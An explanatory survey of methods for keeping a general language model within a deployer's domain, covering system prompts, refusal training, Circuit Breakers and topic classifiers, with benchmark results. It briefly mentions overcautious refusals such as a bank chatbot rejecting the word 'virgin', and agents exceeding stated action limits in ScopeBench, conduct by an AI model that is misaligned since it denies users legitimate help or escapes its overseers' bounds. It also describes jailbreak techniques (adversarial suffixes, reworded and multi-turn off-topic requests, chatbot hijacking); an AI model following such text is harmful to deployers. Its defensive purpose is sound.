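# Methods for Restricting a General Language Model's Answers to an Intended Domain

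## What it means to keep a general model inside one domain

A large language model is a program that continues text. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, so the same model can discuss medicine, write computer code, compose verse and explain tax law. Companies and public bodies use such models to build narrow services, such as an advice line, a shop assistant or a help desk for one product. These services need the model's fluency but only a small part of its range. The set of answers (or questions) that a service should handle is its domain, and everything else is out-of-domain. Researchers have no settled name for the task of keeping a model inside its domain. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call it "scoping" in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*.

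Take a health advice chatbot that a national health service offers to the public. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use such a chatbot as their opening example. Three people write to it:

- "My daughter has had a fever for three days. Should she see a doctor?"
- "How do I declare rental income on my tax return?"
- "Does my employer have to pay me while I recover from an operation?"

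The first request belongs to the domain and the second does not, although the second is harmless and the underlying model could probably answer it well. The third is borderline. It concerns employment law, but the people who ask it are patients, and a health service whose doctors write sick notes may want to help them. No technique can settle that case, so the deployer (the organisation that runs the chatbot) has to decide what the service is for before any method can enforce the decision.

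### Why deployers care

The plainest reason to keep a general model inside one domain is cost. Suppliers commonly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so every off-topic conversation adds to the bill. In March 2026 developers noticed that the ordering chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle would also write Python code. Wright's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026) recounts that one developer worked out how to reach the chatbot from other software and another connected it to a coding tool. Chipotle then changed the product. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) warned of significant wasted spending, but a law professor whom Wright interviewed thought the activity made no meaningful difference to Chipotle's costs. Neither article gives a figure, so the amount of money at stake is unclear.

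Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots say. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. According to a University of Sydney article (2026), the tribunal ruled that the chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company owns its outputs. The invented policy concerned the airline's own business, so a domain restriction would not have stopped it. But the ruling also matters for off-topic answers, because a health service whose chatbot gives bad tax advice can hardly count on blaming the chatbot.

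The best-documented recent incident involved a risk to a company's reputation. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that a user had got the clothing company Gap's shopping chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the start-up that supplied the software, apologised to Gap. Its head of communications blamed a "bad actor" who had attacked more than a dozen of its clients' chatbots. By her account, quoted in EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra's detection system caught every attempt except the one on Gap, where the safeguards were misconfigured.

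The Information's reporters also tried two other company chatbots, which answered off-topic questions without any trickery. One, from the search software company Glean, recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about twenty, then answered medical and legal questions about a guest who gets hurt. The other, from AutoRabit, a firm that helps developers manage code, gave advice on a first dose of magic mushrooms. A deployer therefore has to consider ordinary visitors who simply ask off-topic questions as well as attackers who work to get them answered.

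### How a model produces an answer, and where to intervene

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different answers.

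The likelihood of an answer is the probability that the model gives to the whole of it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write L for the generalist model (the capable model that proposes the answers), x for everything it reads beforehand, and y for an answer of N tokens. Then

L(y | x) = l(y₁ | x) × l(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × l(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1}),

where l is the model's probability for one next token, given all the text before it. These products shrink quickly. Ten tokens with a probability of one half each give a likelihood of about one in a thousand, and a hundred such tokens give less than one in 10³⁰. A tiny likelihood is therefore no sign that something is wrong with an answer. Any particular long answer is improbable, including the good ones.

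In the text x, the deployer usually places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The health chatbot's prompt might be "Answer only questions about health, and decline everything else." Yunis and colleagues tested a similar prompt, which named the permitted task and told the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to any other request.

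A system prompt and further training on examples of refusal both rely on the same network that would write the tax advice to refuse instead. Alternatively, a separate classifier (a program that sorts texts into classes) can read the request and block it before the model answers, or a judge can examine the finished answer and withhold it if it does not belong. Blocking a request early saves the computation needed to write an answer. Judging afterwards takes more computation, but it checks what the user would actually receive, which helps when someone has disguised a tax question as a medical one. Deployers can combine these methods. After the Chipotle episode, the industry analyst Ian Jacobs, quoted by CX Foundation, advised companies to enforce scope in the product as a whole and "not just in the prompt".

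### Out-of-domain, harmful, unanswerable

Being out-of-domain is different from being harmful, though the usual examples are both. A request for help with tax fraud is out-of-domain for the health chatbot and harmful anywhere, but the question about rental income is out-of-domain and harmless. A reply that gives the wrong dose of a child's medicine is in-domain and dangerous. General safety training is therefore not enough to keep a model in its domain. Makers train their models to refuse toxic requests, but Yunis and colleagues point out that such models will still answer practically anything else, relevant or not.

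Restricting a model to a domain prevents only some harmful answers. In 2023 a supermarket's meal planner, given toxic ingredients, suggested a recipe that would have produced chlorine gas. Emde and colleagues list this among the cases where restriction would help. That seems true only if the deployer defines the domain as edible recipes, because the answer would still fall within a domain of recipes in general.

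Unanswerable questions are a separate problem. Many chatbots look up documents and give them to the model along with the question, but sometimes the documents do not contain the answer. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) study such questions in *ELOQ*. In one example, the question is how a footballer's catching ability influenced his team's decision to draft him, but the accompanying news article never discusses that decision. The question looks relevant to the article, which can lead a model to invent an answer. Peng and colleagues call such questions "out-of-scope", which is confusing because the term sounds like the opposite of scoping as Yunis and colleagues use the word. The remedies also differ. A question to the health chatbot about a medicine missing from its documents is still within its domain, so the chatbot should say that it lacks the information or search again, whereas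 someone who asks about rental income needs to go elsewhere.

### Drawing the line

Emde and colleagues divide the set of all possible token sequences, including nonsensical ones, into three parts. The domain contains the answers the deployer wants. The forbidden set, F, contains the out-of-domain answers the deployer wants to prevent. The remaining sequences are also out-of-domain, but there is no need to prevent them.

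These are sets of answers, not questions. When the chatbot replies to the rental-income question with "Sorry, I can only help with health questions", the question is out-of-domain, but the answer is what the deployer wants.

Emde and colleagues propose two questions for deciding whether an out-of-domain answer belongs in F: would anyone have a motive to elicit it, and could it harm users, the deployer or third parties? A yes to either is a reason to consider protection; otherwise, the text can stay in the remainder.

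The first test case from Emde and colleagues is "The sky is blue", repeated three times. It has nothing to do with health, but it stays out of the forbidden set F because no one gains by extracting it and it hurts nobody. A recipe for tax fraud goes into F because someone could gain by extracting it and it could do harm. The love poem is a less obvious case. It looks harmless, but people often ask language models for poems, and the health service pays for the computing each one uses. A deployer might therefore forbid love poems purely to save money. Emde and colleagues offer the two questions, whether anyone gains by extracting a response and whether it does harm, as a practical aid, and two deployers could reasonably answer them differently.

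Another reason to leave nonsense out of F is that the methods are bad at rejecting it. While preparing their experiments, Emde and colleagues found texts that merely repeated a phrase such as "Nanaimo British Columbia". Both language models in the experiment gave these texts higher likelihoods than any others, presumably because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Keeping out every meaningless string would take a deployer a lot of effort, and no user wants such text anyway.

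The two questions do not help with the sick-pay request, because they apply only once the deployer has placed an answer outside the domain. Emde and colleagues regard defining the domain as relatively natural, with whatever belongs to the subject by its meaning included. That is true for fevers and tax returns, but sick pay, health insurance and the cost of a care home are harder to place, and users of a health service will ask about all of them.

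### Two error rates and a threshold

Any restriction method can wrongly refuse an in-domain request or wrongly let an out-of-domain one through. The false rejection rate is the share of in-domain requests or answers that the system refuses. The out-of-domain rejection rate is the share of out-of-domain ones that it refuses. Yunis and colleagues state the ideal as 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

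Most judges compute a score rather than a yes or no, such as an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely a request is to lie outside the domain. The deployer picks the threshold above which requests are refused. At a threshold of 0.9, the health chatbot refuses only the clearest cases and answers some tax questions. At 0.3, it refuses nearly all tax questions, but also some patients' health questions that mention money or work. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a judge whose scores better separate requests inside the domain from those outside it.

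Suppose the health chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 5% are out-of-domain, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the in-domain requests and correctly rejects 95% of the out-of-domain ones.

| | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 9,310 | 25 | 9,335 |
| Refused | 190 | 475 | 665 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The system wrongly refuses 190 people and answers 25 out-of-domain requests. It refuses only 2% of in-domain requests, but these requests are so much more common that more than a quarter of all refusals are wrong. That share grows as out-of-domain requests become rarer. If they made up 1% of the traffic, the same judge would wrongly refuse 198 people and rightly refuse 95.

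Which of the two errors matters more depends on the service. CX Foundation reports that in 2025 the customer chatbot of the bank Virgin Money would not accept the word "virgin", and a member of staff had to answer the customer's question. Such a mistake is embarrassing for a bank, but turning away the parent of a feverish child is worse, so the deployer of a health chatbot may prefer to accept a few more off-topic answers, such as answers about tax.

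### Measured rates and proven limits

The rates in the table come from running a system on a collection of requests, so they hold only for similar requests, and an attacker has good reason to send different ones. In an illustrative example from Emde and colleagues, a health chatbot refuses a plain request for help with tax fraud but supplies a five-point plan when the user adds a string of odd characters. Researchers have found strings that work with many different requests, so a user who discovers one can pass it on. People already share this kind of knowledge. Wright found that the developer who put Chipotle's chatbot into a coding tool also published step-by-step instructions for doing the same with other large companies' chatbots. Once a bypass circulates, a measured rate of 25 answers in 10,000 requests no longer predicts how the system will behave.

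Rare failures are also hard to measure. Emde and colleagues imagine a deployer whose system handles ten requests a second and who could tolerate one forbidden answer a year, or one in about 315 million requests. A test of 10,000 requests with no failures shows only, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

The alternative is to derive a limit mathematically from the way the system works, so that it holds for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet. On their project's web page, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), the same researchers contrast such limits, fixed in advance, with the "cat-and-mouse game" between tested defences and new attacks. A proven limit can still be too loose to be useful, such as a 90% ceiling on the chance of a forbidden answer.

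Deployers can instruct or train the model to refuse out-of-domain requests, or use a separate classifier to screen its inputs or outputs. They know how well these two approaches work mainly from rates measured in tests. A third approach compares how likely each answer is under the general model and under a guide model, usually a smaller one trained only on the domain. This comparison gives a proven upper bound on the probability of each forbidden answer. A fourth approach keeps the system's answers close to those of one or more models that the deployer already considers safer, and its guarantees are relative to those models.

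## Instructing or training the model to refuse

The simplest way to restrict a general model to its domain is to let the model decide which questions to refuse. The deployer describes the domain in the system prompt, or trains the model further on examples of refusal, and adds no other component.

The argument for having the generalist model refuse is that it is usually the part of the system best able to interpret a message. It receives the deployer's instructions and the whole conversation, whereas a separate classifier is often a smaller model and may receive only one message. Suppose a parent writes to the health chatbot, "My daughter's fever is back and I've had to miss work again. Will I still get paid?" A classifier can only accept or block the whole message, but the generalist model can give advice about the fever, explain that it does not handle questions about pay, and suggest asking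 the employer. If the deployer later decides that the service should cover sick pay, changing a sentence of the prompt may be enough.

In experiments, many models answer off-domain questions that are disguised as in-domain ones, such as a tax question presented as a medical one. A model has to find the tax question before it can answer it, so these models answer even though they have what they need to refuse.

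### System prompts under test

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of system prompts. It tests 21 assistants built using only system prompts. For example, BankHelper explains how to check a balance or activate a card, and BookingBot helps people find hotels. Each prompt describes the assistant's role, lists what it may and may not do, warns against attempts to override the rules, supplies a fixed refusal sentence and gives examples of good replies. The prompts are at least a page long, so this is a fair test of the method.

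Each assistant received 50 in-domain questions, which a language model wrote and three people checked. All the assistants received the same out-of-domain questions, 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law. Lei and colleagues then had a language model reword each of these for each assistant, so that it looked like a request in that assistant's domain but kept the same meaning. With translations into Chinese and Hindi, each model's test came to more than 220,000 questions.

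The score combines two rates. Let A be the percentage of in-domain questions that the assistant accepts, which is 100 minus the false rejection rate. Let R be the average of its rejection rates on plain and reworded out-of-domain questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R).

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so an assistant that refuses everything scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50. Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, accepted 99.6% of in-domain questions but refused only 69.7% of plain out-of-domain questions and 4.2% of reworded ones. R, the average of the two refusal rates, is therefore 37.0, and the score is 53.9. The table gives English results for selected models, in percent.

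| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain refused | Reworded refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
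| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B (open) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

The three flagship closed models refused nearly all the plain off-topic questions, so a system prompt may be enough for visitors who merely stray off topic. When the questions were reworded, GPT-5 answered more than a third of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered fewer than one in a hundred. The cheaper closed models, which a company might choose for a shop assistant, were much less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most plain questions but refused most reworded ones, perhaps because the contrived wording looked like an attack.

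The single score can also mislead a deployer. Mistral 24B ranks above Qwen-3 235B, but it refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. A health service with few hostile users would do better with Qwen.

The results in Chinese and Hindi follow the same broad pattern, though many models refused more of the reworded questions in those languages. Qwen-3 235B refused 39.6% of them in Chinese and 61.6% in Hindi while still accepting nearly all in-domain questions. Mistral 24B also refused more of them in Hindi, but it accepted only 49.0% of in-domain questions in that language.

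Lei and colleagues also compared versions of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. The average score in English was 58.1 without reasoning and 44.2 with it, and they suggest that reasoning helps a model find justifications for answering. But reasoning raised the score at two of the seven sizes, and at 30B the score rose from 65.1 to 88.6, the best result of any open model. At those two sizes, the developer had released a separately trained reasoning model, while at the other five, the same model ran with reasoning switched on or off. How a developer trains the reasoning therefore probably matters more than whether the model reasons. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), by contrast, calls reasoning highly promising for getting models to obey system prompts, especially long and complex ones.

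### Why models answer questions they should refuse

When the model fails on reworded questions, it seems to recognize what it is being asked but not apply the rule. Lei and colleagues checked the answers to questions reworded for BankHelper and found that Llama-3.3 70B still chose the right option 71.3% of the time, against 83.5% for the plain versions. It could hardly have done so without recognizing the original exam questions.

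*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) traces such failures to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. That training rewards the model for answering all sorts of questions, and a few paragraphs of system prompt have to overcome the resulting tendency to answer. This weakens the argument that the model should decide which questions to refuse because it understands them best, since a model can understand a question very well and still be strongly biased towards answering it.

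A model becomes more likely to answer out-of-domain questions once it has answered one. In an experiment with a human-resources assistant, Lei and colleagues first sent a reworded out-of-domain question that the model was known to answer, then another out-of-domain question. After answering the first, Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on reworded ones. Mistral 24B still refused almost every plain question, but its refusal rate on reworded ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. This is likely because language models continue the text before them, which now includes an example of the assistant answering off-topic. A test that sends one question per conversation will miss this effect.

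The wording of the system prompt also greatly affects which questions a model refuses. Lei and colleagues cut each prompt down to its opening paragraph and then restored the rest in steps, up to eight paragraphs. With one paragraph, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.4% of plain out-of-domain questions. With six it refused 84.6%, but with all eight only 70.7%. It never refused more than 5% of reworded questions. For Mistral 24B, the longer prompt raised refusals of reworded questions from 6.8% to 76.6% but lowered acceptance of in-domain questions from 90.6% to 71.7%. Writing a detailed prompt is worthwhile, but the deployer has to test each revision, even one that only adds rules.

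### Reminders and amplified prompts

The model reads the system prompt first and the user's message last, so Lei and colleagues tried two reminders placed after the user's message. One directs the model back to the system prompt, and the other asks it to restate the user's question in its shortest form. Both also require the model to declare whether it will answer or refuse before it writes anything else, so some of the gain may come from forcing an explicit decision.

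The reminder of the system prompt had the largest effects, in both directions. The table shows English results in percent, before and after.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Reworded refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 4.2 → 85.4 | 53.9 → 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 → 86.2 | 24.0 → 96.8 | 65.1 → 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 63.4 → 73.4 | 89.0 → 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 → 56.6 | 37.3 → 93.8 | 79.9 → 71.4 |
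| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 69.3 | 63.8 → 51.2 |

A few added lines worked on Llama where a page-long system prompt had failed, which supports the view that the model already had the information it needed. But the same lines would make a health chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite turn away more than four in ten patients. In Hindi, they reduced Mistral 24B's acceptance of in-domain questions from 66.6% to 18.6%. Asking for a restatement usually had a smaller effect. It raised Llama's refusals of reworded questions only to 37.1%, and it lowered Flash-Lite's in-domain acceptance by about 15 points instead of 40.

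Dong and colleagues amplify the system prompt by arithmetic instead of words. At each step a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Their method runs the model twice, once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". Write z_sys and z_def for the two sets of logits. The software then draws the next token using

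z = z_sys + α × (z_sys − z_def).

With α = 0 this is ordinary generation. A larger α favours tokens that the deployer's prompt makes more likely than the default prompt does. If the health chatbot's prompt raises the logit of "Sorry" as the first word of a reply, amplification raises it further. The method needs no training but does require access to the logits and a second run of the model for every token.

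On a sample of OffTopicEval questions, setting α to 1 raised Llama-3.1 8B's refusals of plain out-of-domain questions from 17.9% to 60.6%, and of reworded ones from 1.4% to 15.4%. Its acceptance of in-domain questions fell from 98.9% to 72.5%, and to 43.9% at α = 2. In-domain acceptance fell for all five models, although Dong and colleagues describe it as stable. Amplification mostly trades fewer answers to out-of-domain questions for more refusals of in-domain ones. In some models this trade is favourable. At α = 2, Qwen-2.5 14B's in-domain acceptance fell by 14 points, while its refusals rose by 26 points on plain out-of-domain questions and 23 on reworded ones.

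A related technique, activation steering, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Lei and colleagues ran a model with an assistant's normal prompt and with an inverted prompt that told it to refuse in-domain questions and accept the rest. They then added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's activations as it ran. In a small trial with three models and two assistants, this raised the scores by 3 to 17 points after they searched for the best layer and steering strength in each case. *EnSToM* (2025) applies steering to keep dialogue systems on topic, and *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies it to refuse out-of-scope questions about images.

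### Training on examples of refusal

If post-training creates the bias towards answering, more training might remove it for one domain. Yunis and colleagues, at IBM, compared several ways of doing so. They drew requests from a public collection of language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, summarising news or working out the result of a small program. In each experiment, they chose one or more kinds of task as the domain and treated the others as out-of-domain. They normally trained on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject, then tested each model on new requests of the same kinds and on kinds absent from training.

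The models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters in most experiments, were small even in 2024, so the comparison between methods is now more useful than the absolute rates. The researchers compared four methods with a plain system prompt:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given answer. For in-domain requests this is the reference answer from the collection, and for the rest it is "I cannot answer that."
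- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For an in-domain request the reference answer is preferred to the refusal, and for an out-of-domain request the refusal is preferred.
- A probe leaves the model unchanged. It averages the model's activations over the request, layer by layer, and a small neural network uses the result to accept or reject. A deployer can calibrate its threshold, as with any separate classifier.
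- Circuit Breakers, which Zou and colleagues devised in 2024 to stop dangerous answers, trains the model so that its internal processing of out-of-domain requests breaks down.

Circuit Breakers needs a fuller explanation. Let θ be the model's original weights and Δ the change that training makes to them. Let rep_θ(x) be the activations that the original model produces in certain chosen layers for a request x, and rep_θ+Δ(x) those of the changed model. Training minimises two terms, one for requests to accept, x_a, and one for requests to reject, x_r:

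L_a = ‖rep_θ(x_a) − rep_θ+Δ(x_a)‖²

L_r = max{0, cos(rep_θ(x_r), rep_θ+Δ(x_r))}

The term L_a is the squared distance between the old and new activations. It penalises any change in how the model processes an in-domain request. In the term L_r, cos is the cosine of the angle between old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising L_r turns the activations for an out-of-domain request away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. Beyond that point the max holds the term at zero, so training has no reason to push further. The total loss is α(t)L_a + β(t)L_r, where the weights α(t) and β(t) change on a schedule as training proceeds. (This α has nothing to do with the one that sets the strength of a system prompt.)

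This loss does not train the model to decline politely. Yunis and colleagues asked a sentiment analysis model trained this way to write a letter to its younger self, and it repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. They counted such repetition as a refusal. A health service could not send that output to someone who asked about rental income, so it would need a filter to recognise the broken text and replace it with a proper message.

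### How the choice of examples changes the ranking

One experiment shows that the choice of out-of-domain examples matters a lot. The permitted domain was six kinds of language task, including summarising and writing dialogue, and the only examples to reject were mathematics problems and program execution. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answers to in-domain requests match the reference answers.

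| Method | Task score | In-domain refused | Out-of-domain refused, kinds in training | Out-of-domain refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |

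Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse requests for mathematics and programs, but it then refused new kinds of request less often than the model without fine-tuning, given the same system prompt. Results varied widely between tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain. If a health service trained its chatbot only on refusals of tax questions, the training could make the chatbot more likely to answer other unrelated requests, such as requests for love poems.

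The ranking of methods changed when Yunis and colleagues spread the same number of examples over more kinds of task. Supervised fine-tuning became much stronger, while Circuit Breakers compared best with fine-tuning when the examples covered few kinds of task. Variety mattered more than the number of examples, and most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. For the health chatbot, a few hundred examples covering tax, poetry, code, travel and homework would probably work better than thousands about tax.

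The researchers also tested narrow domains, for example by training models to summarise news and refuse other kinds of summary. Every training method could produce this kind of restriction when the examples to refuse included neighbouring tasks. Without those examples, the results varied a good deal between methods and tasks. The refusal examples for a chatbot about children's illnesses should therefore include adult medicine as well as unrelated topics such as poems and tax.

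Applying Circuit Breakers after fine-tuning often combines the strengths of both methods, but not reliably. In the table, the combination keeps the high task score of fine-tuning and raises the rejection rate for new kinds of request from 28% to 54%, still well below the rate for Circuit Breakers alone. In a second experiment, with mathematics and programming as the domain, the combination refused 26% of in-domain requests, while fine-tuning alone refused none and Circuit Breakers alone refused 16%.

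The model scored higher on the permitted task after fine-tuning because it had trained on reference answers to in-domain requests, which has little to do with restriction. Circuit Breakers preserves the original model's processing of in-domain requests, including its faults. The table shows the same 10% false rejection rate with the system prompt alone and with Circuit Breakers.

Yunis and colleagues then attacked the trained models with misleading instructions, earlier turns of conversation and automated searches for a wording that worked. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning did poorly. Circuit Breakers and the probe resisted the attacks better, but the probe tended to refuse in-domain requests, and the researchers say none of the methods came close to perfect. They partly explain the results by how the methods changed the model's activations. Fine-tuning and DPO changed the activations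 mainly near the end of the prompt, whereas Circuit Breakers changed them throughout, which may leave fewer ways to attack the model.

Circuit Breakers was also the hardest method to tune. Small changes in the number of training steps could greatly change its performance, and the best layers to target differed between models. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the available examples cover only a narrow range.

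### Teaching a model to follow any domain description

A model trained for one domain needs retraining when the domain changes. Some researchers have instead tried to train models to stay within whatever domain the system prompt describes. Lei and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with ten assistants and 2,000 examples, but the training reduced refusals of plain out-of-domain questions. Qwen-3 4B's refusal rate on these questions fell from 59.6% to 2.9%. Gemma-3 27B also refused far fewer of them, although it refused more reworded questions than before.

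An earlier effort at NVIDIA went much better. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) used language models to write 1,080 conversations in nine fields, including health, banking and travel. Each conversation follows a detailed system prompt. The researchers then inserted distractors, user messages that lead away from the assigned subject. In a conversation about booking a flight, one distractor is "How do I get my pilot's license?" The correct reply is a standard refusal, after which the conversation can return to the flight.

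They trained a 43-billion-parameter model on these conversations but left out banking to test whether the training carried over to a new field. The model's refusal rate on banking distractors written by GPT-4 rose from 23% to 99%, with almost no false rejections.

Distractors written by people were harder to refuse. Two specialists wrote five for each of 20 banking conversations, and the same trained model refused 75% of them, up from 10% before training. A version trained on conversations generated by another language model, Mixtral, refused 95%, but its false rejection rate rose from 0.5% to about 3%. GPT-4 Turbo, with no extra training, refused 53%. Human-written distractors are harder because they stray less from the topic. Machine-written ones tend to change the subject abruptly, for example by asking for a book recommendation in the middle of a flight booking, while a person is more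 likely to ask about the best beaches near Miami once the flight to Miami is confirmed. The figures are rough because they come from only 100 human-written distractors in one field, but they suggest that tests with machine-written distractors can overstate how well a model refuses off-topic questions.

This training did not make the models less useful in general. When Sreedhar and colleagues added the conversations to another model's training data, its score on a standard test of helpfulness rose slightly, from 7.26 to 7.42.

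Most later training sets address conflicting instructions, a broader problem than staying on topic. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* introduced RealGuardrails, a set of demonstrations based on realistic system prompts, and found DPO with examples of bad answers very effective. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions first, followed by those of the application's developer, those of the user, and text returned by tools. The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with those ranked above it. If the system prompt permits only health advice, for example, the model should ignore a user's request for tax advice.

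During training, a second model searched for user messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break its instructions, and a short program checked each response. Some tasks counted refusal as a failure, so GPT-5-Mini could not succeed by refusing everything. Its average pass rate across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Training also slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations, from 71% to 66%.

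This training used instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. Deciding whether a question about sick pay belongs to the health domain is a different kind of judgement, which these results do not directly measure. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also relies on programs, building its training pairs from two conflicting text-processing instructions and running code for each to produce the two responses.

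The flagship models in OffTopicEval date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The closest evidence on newer models comes from AI agents that must stay within stated limits on their actions. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models stayed within those limits in between 34.4% and 86.7% of runs. These rates probably understate compliance somewhat, because the automated judge sometimes flagged acceptable behaviour. The most capable models varied widely, so greater ability does not guarantee greater compliance. Limits on an agent's actions differ from limits on a chatbot's subject, but the results give deployers little reason to assume, without testing, that a newer model will stay in its domain.

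### What a measured refusal rate guarantees

Instruction or training does not guarantee refusal, so a deployer can only measure how often the model refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95.2% of the reworded questions in OffTopicEval, so it answered about one in 21. A user whose first attempt fails can reword the request and try again. Lei and colleagues did this with a further transformation and got both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus to answer coding questions, although the assistants' system prompts forbade it.

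The rate also applies only to the combination of model, system prompt, language and conversation length that was tested. When the supplier updates the model or the health service adds a paragraph about sick pay to the system prompt, the rate may change, and the deployer has to run the tests again.

Neither a system prompt nor any of these training methods provides a certified limit, which is a known maximum probability of tax advice that holds for every possible prompt.

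## Separate classifiers that accept or reject

A deployer can leave the generalist model unchanged and put a separate classifier in front of it to block out-of-domain requests. The model never receives the question about rental income, so its tendency to answer everything does no harm.

The main argument for a separate classifier is that it saves computing. It only has to produce a score, so it can be far smaller than the model that writes the answers, and a request it blocks needs no further computing. It is also easy to replace. The health service can retrain the classifier when it decides to cover sick pay, and it can change the supplier of its generalist model without training a new classifier. A deployer can also set the threshold on the score to give a provable limit on how often the system turns away a patient with a proper question.

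### Training a detector on invented requests

A classifier learns from example requests, but a service that has not yet opened has none. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, addressed this by having a language model generate synthetic requests. They built their classifier for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which has used it internally since September 2024. Newer and larger classifiers have followed, but most still rely on synthetic examples.

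The detector takes the chatbot's system prompt and the user's message as input and estimates the probability that the message is off-topic for that prompt. Because the system prompt describes the domain, the same detector can serve both a health chatbot and a tax chatbot.

Chua and colleagues first defined misuse as any message irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt. They also listed awkward cases, such as very short messages, messages in several languages and deliberate attempts to get round the scope.

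They then gave these descriptions to GPT-4o, which wrote system prompts and, for each prompt, both on-topic and off-topic messages. By default, a language model tends to repeat the same few examples, so the researchers varied the field, length and style, and added random words to the instructions. This produced more than two million prompt-message pairs, half of them off-topic.

Finally, they trained small language models on a sample of the pairs, using two designs. A bi-encoder turns each text separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another small network compares the two embeddings. A cross-encoder reads both texts joined together, so it can relate a word in the message to a word in the system prompt, but it works less well with long prompts. The bi-encoder started from a model with only 33 million parameters. Either design could check a pair in about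 0.03 seconds on a modest graphics processor.

The table shows results on 17,201 invented pairs held out from training. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall is the out-of-domain rejection rate.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o Mini as a judge, untrained | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o told to refuse, no classifier | 0.94 | 0.97 |
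| Similarity of the two embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Half of the test messages were off-topic, and the gap between the cross-encoder's precision of 0.99 and GPT-4o Mini's 0.95 would widen if fewer were. At 5%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the same error rates would make about one in six of the cross-encoder's refusals wrong, and about half of GPT-4o Mini's. Measuring only how similar the two embeddings are missed most off-topic messages. Similarity is a poor substitute for relevance, because a parent's sentence about a feverish child may not look much like a page of instructions for a health chatbot.

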